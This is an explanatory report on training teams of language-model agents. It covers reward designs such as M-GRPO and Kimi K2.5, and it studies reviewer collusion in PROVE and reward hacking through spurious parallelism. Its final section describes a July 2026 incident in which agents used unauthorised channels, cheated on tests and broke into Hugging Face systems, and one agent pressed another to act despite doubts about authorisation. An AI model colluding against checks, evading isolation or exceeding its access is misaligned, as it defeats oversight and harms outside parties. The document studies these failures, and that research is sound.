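The quality score in Language Self-Play gives the two roles a common interest in fooling the model that awards it. Consider two partners whose shared answer contains an error that the judge will miss unless one of them mentions it. Each gets 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails:

| Rewards (A, B) | B keeps quiet | B exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps quiet | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
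| A exposes the error | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Neither agent can gain by exposing the error, and each loses if it does so while the other keeps quiet. Training on this reward therefore discourages the agents from honestly reporting the error. A debate opponent, by contrast, earns its reward by exposing it.

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in agents that review each other's work over ten episodes. The rules allow an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete work log. In the main test the log is too long to send, so the agents should always reject. But both agents earn 10 points whenever either one's verdict matches whether the work was right. If each agent's work is right 87% of the time, each agent receives on average 17.4 points when both accept, 10 when only one does and 2.6 when both reject.

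The untrained model followed the rule in the first episode. After repeated feedback that its rejections were wrong, it wrote itself notes that relaxed the rule, and both agents accepted in 65.0% of episodes. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, although it requires no intent to deceive and most of the accepted work was correct.

The training method leaves the game's feedback unchanged but computes the updates from a different reward. Accepting without the log carries a penalty of 1, and rejecting without it carries none. With the log, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. A separate reward for the agent's own task keeps its work from getting worse while it learns to review. An outcome-based reward with an added penalty for accepting bad work would be fragile, because the penalty would have to grow as the agent's partners improved. With partners right 87% of the time, it would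 have to be more than 11 times the ordinary reward.

Training reduced collusion to 1.0% of episodes, while success on the agents' own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. In games where the log could be sent, the model still accepted work about 92% of the time once the log had arrived, as it had before training, so it had not just learned to reject everything. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, so the change in its behavior did not depend on having a trained partner.

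All of this took place in one environment, where a program can compare text to confirm that the log arrived. If someone had to judge whether the evidence was good enough, as with a written proof, the agents could learn to exploit that judge next.

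## Training large teams of agents at leading laboratories

Almost all the experiments described so far trained two or three agents at a time, and most used small models. Companies now run much larger teams. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents worked for 88 hours and used 130 billion tokens, according to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher.

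OpenAI trains its models for this kind of teamwork but has not published its algorithms. Two Chinese companies, Ant Group and Moonshot AI, have described their methods, which give some idea of what such training involves.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

Most public information about this training comes from Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI and gave several interviews in 2026. Brown explained that OpenAI sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to achieve objectives together, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms part of this. OpenAI turns on "multi-agent" features in some of its training and evaluation samples. An agent with these features can delegate work to other agents, which can communicate with one another.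 In most samples, agents are supposed to stay isolated.

Brown called this behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. Brown attributes the later success mainly to the models becoming more general and more powerful. This is plausible, since only the larger models learned to work as a team in Sokoban, but it leaves out whatever OpenAI changed in the training itself.

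OpenAI has not said whether teammates share one reward, how it divides credit among them, or whether it updates every agent or only some. Its developer documentation lists tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt sub-agents. It recommends sub-agents for independent tasks and the main agent for short tasks and dependent steps. This fits Su and Wu's theory, in which teams need the fewest samples when subtasks are independent, but the documentation covers only how to use a team. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, the survey from May 2026, likewise does not claim that OpenAI has published a multi-agent training objective for Codex, its programming agent.

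### M-GRPO: a main agent and its sub-agents

*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), from Imperial College London and Ant Group, describes a team of agents trained to answer questions by searching the web. A main agent plans, hands out subtasks and writes the final answer. A sub-agent searches, reads web pages and reports back. The two have separate weights. The main agent may call the sub-agent twice in one rollout and eight times in the next, so the amount of training data for the sub-agent varies.

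Their method, M-GRPO, gives the main agent one reward per rollout and the sub-agent one reward per call:

main agent's reward = 0.1 · valid format + 0.9 · correct answer,

sub-agent's reward = 0.1 · valid format + 0.4 · main agent's answer correct + 0.5 · quality of the call.

A language model rates the quality of each call. Output in an invalid format earns 0, whatever else is right about it.

Hong and colleagues call the balance between 0.4 and 0.5 crucial. They argue that too much weight on the final answer would make a good search lose reward for mistakes made elsewhere, while too much on the rating could teach the sub-agent to please the judge without helping the team. This is sensible, but they report no runs with other weights.

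The team produces eight rollouts for each question, and the method computes advantages within two groups. The main agent's eight rewards form one group, as in ordinary GRPO. The sub-agent's calls from all eight rollouts form the second group, which has its own mean and standard deviation.

Hong and colleagues keep this second group at a fixed size by setting a target number of calls per rollout, chosen so that about 99% of rollouts stay within it. The target in the experiments was eight. The software duplicates randomly chosen calls when a rollout has fewer than eight and drops calls at random when it has more, so each question always supplies 8 main-agent records and 64 sub-agent records.

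A smaller case shows the arithmetic. Take two rollouts and a target of four calls, and let the judge's ratings run from 0 to 1. The successful rollout has two calls, and the software happens to copy each of them once. The failed rollout has four calls and needs no copies. The eight records have a mean reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.255:

| Rollout | Judge's rating of the call | Reward | Records | Advantage |
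|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 0.9 | 0.95 | 2 | +1.37 |
| Succeeded | 0.3 | 0.65 | 2 | +0.20 |
| Failed | 0.9 (two calls) | 0.55 | 2 | −0.20 |
| Failed | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1 | −0.98 |
| Failed | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1 | −1.77 |

The update encourages a poor search because the team succeeded and discourages two good ones because it failed. A call in a failed rollout needs a rating 0.8 higher to earn the same reward as a call in a successful one. If good searches make success more likely, such errors average out over many rollouts, but they add noise. Comparing calls with different subtasks adds more noise because calls with hard subtasks tend to look worse than calls with easy ones. AT-GRPO avoids this second problem by comparing only replies to the same prompt.

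Copying also changes each call's weight. With a target of eight, a call in a two-call rollout has on average four times the weight of a call in an eight-call rollout. ReMA's division by the number of turns has the same effect, and Zhang and colleagues blamed that division for lazy agents. The risk of lazy agents is smaller here because the main agent decides how many calls to make, and the copying affects only the sub-agent's update.

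The objective as printed also clips a single probability ratio for an agent's whole output, which is the product of the ratios of all its steps. If each token in a 1,000-token report has a ratio of 1.001, the product is about 2.7, far above the usual limit of 1.2. A tiny change to every token can therefore stop a good report from contributing to the next update.

The two models train on separate servers and exchange rewards through a shared database. Each agent's update uses only its own messages, so no gradients need to pass between the servers.

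### Does the sub-agent need training too?

Hong and colleagues started both agents from Qwen3-30B-A3B and trained in two stages. In the first, they used simple questions to teach the answer format. In the second, they used harder questions that the untrained team usually got wrong, and compared three set-ups: training both agents, training only the main agent, and training a single agent that had the sub-agent's tools.

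Training both gave the highest reward, and the single agent had the lowest. Training both also beat training only the main agent on three benchmarks of web research and general assistance (GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA). The scores average three test runs of each saved model, which reduces noise from testing but not from training. The team of agents also used 64 chips, compared with 32 for the single agent.

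Training seems to have improved how the main agent delegates. The Decoder gives the example of a question about an invasive fish. The untrained main agent asked for a general search on clownfish as an invasive species, while the trained one asked for species that had become invasive after pet owners released them.

In a further comparison, training worked better with evened-out batches. However, the version without them was an earlier implementation that also trained on older rollouts, so it isn't clear how much the copying and dropping contributed.

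### Kimi K2.5: training only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI made the opposite choice for Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters. The model acts as an orchestrator, splitting a task into parts and creating sub-agents to work on them in parallel. According to Kimi's announcement, it can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. The May 2026 survey calls Kimi K2.5 the most openly documented industrial case of trained orchestration, although Moonshot has not published enough detail to reproduce the training.

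According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), reinforcement learning updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen copies of models saved earlier in training. Like web search results, their reports enter the orchestrator's context but contribute no gradient.

Moonshot gives two reasons for training only the orchestrator. It avoids dividing credit among the agents, and it makes training more stable because the sub-agents don't change while the orchestrator learns to use them. To save compute, Moonshot began with small sub-agents and later switched to larger ones.

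Frozen sub-agents cannot learn from the team's results. This was a noticeable drawback in Hong and colleagues' experiments, but their frozen sub-agent had trained only on simple questions, and Moonshot's sub-agents probably had less left to learn. The results don't conflict, because neither group tested its choice on the other's models.

### How to reward parallel work

An orchestrator can fail to learn parallel work by doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. It resembles the planner in ReMA that did the reasoner's job, except that here no partner is learning to be idle. Moonshot's reward has three parts:

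reward = λ₁ · sub-agents created + λ₂ · share of subtasks finished + quality of the result.

The first term encourages the orchestrator to try delegating. On its own, it would also reward creating dozens of sub-agents with nothing useful to do, a form of reward hacking that Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The second term therefore rewards finished subtasks. An orchestrator could still earn both rewards by assigning trivial subtasks, but λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

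Moonshot also limits the length of an episode by its critical steps, which approximate how long someone would have to wait:

critical steps = sum over stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the longest-running sub-agent).

Suppose a task requires researching ten companies, at six steps each, and then writing a summary in one step. A single agent needs 61 steps. If the orchestrator spends one step creating ten sub-agents, one per company, they work in parallel for six steps, and the summary brings the total to 8. If it instead gives five companies to one sub-agent and one company each to five others, the total is 1 + 30 + 1 = 32. An even division of work therefore scores better on this measure.

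Under the formula, padding earns no reward but is not penalized, although the survey describes the measure as a penalty for padding. Ten extra sub-agents on pointless six-step tasks would nearly double the computing but leave the total at 8, because the measure reflects time rather than the total amount of computing.

The training tasks also encourage delegation because many of them, such as searching many independent sources or downloading many files, are too long for one agent to finish within its step limit. The prompts never tell the orchestrator to work in parallel.

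During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. In searches for many items, the team finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The team's F1 score was 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for the single agent. F1 combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of wanted items that were found. According to Moonshot's product material, a later version, Kimi K2.6, can use up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, but the survey does not treat those figures as evidence about training.

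### Returns to team size

Brown told Patel that a team of agents can use more computing on a problem without taking longer. A team is less efficient than a single agent because none of its agents has the whole context. Xu Chao, who reported on the interview for Wallstreetcn, also lists duplicated work and communication overhead as sources of inefficiency.

Understanding AI, citing the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, reports that Anthropic saw the largest improvement between one agent and ten, and much smaller gains from further agents. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so adding agents beyond ten mostly made the work faster.

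Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applies a model from economics to the same question. In its standard form, N agents work N^λ times as fast as one, where λ is 1 if the work divides perfectly and lower if the agents get in each other's way. Ord estimates a λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is similar to estimates for teams of people. This gives:

| Agents | Speed-up with λ = 0.5 | Speed-up with λ = 0.7 |
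|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 |

If these values held for the Navier–Stokes run, a single agent would have needed between one and six years to do what 10,000 agents did in 88 hours, and 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days. This is a rough extrapolation, because OpenAI used a different, unreleased model and λ may change with team size. Brown said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000, but OpenAI had not checked because such runs are very expensive.

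Brown gave the multi-agent method less than 10% of the credit for the result and most of the rest to the strength of the model. He worked on the method, and his estimate is a judgement made without a single-agent run for comparison. It is consistent with the arithmetic if credit refers to what the system was able to solve, but the team was necessary if the result had to arrive within a week.

A paper of 17 September 2026 from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley suggests that teams can improve results as well as save time. Understanding AI reports that teams scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. One task was completed only by a team. The advantage was greatest on long tasks where agents could check their progress. Anthropic's figures don't contradict this, since the teams that caught up had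 10 or 30 agents, not one. But the Microsoft and Berkeley result rests on a few examples. All these comparisons vary the number of agents but not their training, so they don't show how much a model gains from learning to work in a team.

### The Hugging Face incident and learned cooperation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated when they were supposed to work alone. During internal cybersecurity tests, they communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 took part in the attack.

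OpenAI reported in August that it had trained models to cooperate on shared tasks through an approved tool, and that some agents without the tool also found ways to communicate in training runs that began in May and June. The first known message, on 12 May, asked other agents for a missing file. Monitoring showed that unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. In July, the agents divided up work, offered each other help and sometimes put the group's projects ahead of their own tasks.

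OpenAI says it believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from multi-agent training, meaning that models trained to cooperate using approved tools also cooperated without them. The rise during training fits this explanation, but ordinary rewards could also have caused it. OpenAI observed that the communication often began when an agent left a note as a memory aid and other agents found it. If reading notes helps an agent solve its own task, reinforcement learning encourages it, even if the model has never trained in a team.

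An individual reward explains less well why agents spent effort on other agents' tasks. Under GRPO, helping another attempt at the same problem would lower the helper's own advantage, because it raises the group's mean reward. A shared reward would encourage such help. This makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, but nobody outside the company can say how much more plausible without knowing its algorithm. The direct test would be to repeat a training run without the multi-agent samples and count the unauthorised messages, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe such a run.

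Outside investigators did not examine the cause either. Redwood Research, which investigated with METR, states that the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* points out that outsiders cannot tell whether any large multi-agent training run with imperfect isolation would lead to such an attack, or only one with an unusual training recipe.

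According to Xu Chao's report, Brown blames misalignment rather than the multi-agent design, because cooperative agents can also work together towards a wrong reward. The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI names cheating on the tests as a main cause of the incident, and multi-agent training may have taught the agents to cheat together. These agents had separate tasks, unlike the colluding reviewers in PROVE, who earned points from each other's verdicts.

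OpenAI also found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. In one exchange, an agent paused because it doubted that an action was authorised, and another agent told it to proceed and gave it a deadline. If a model trains only with teammates that share its objective, it rarely gains anything by questioning their requests. OpenAI has not said whether its training teams include agents with conflicting goals.
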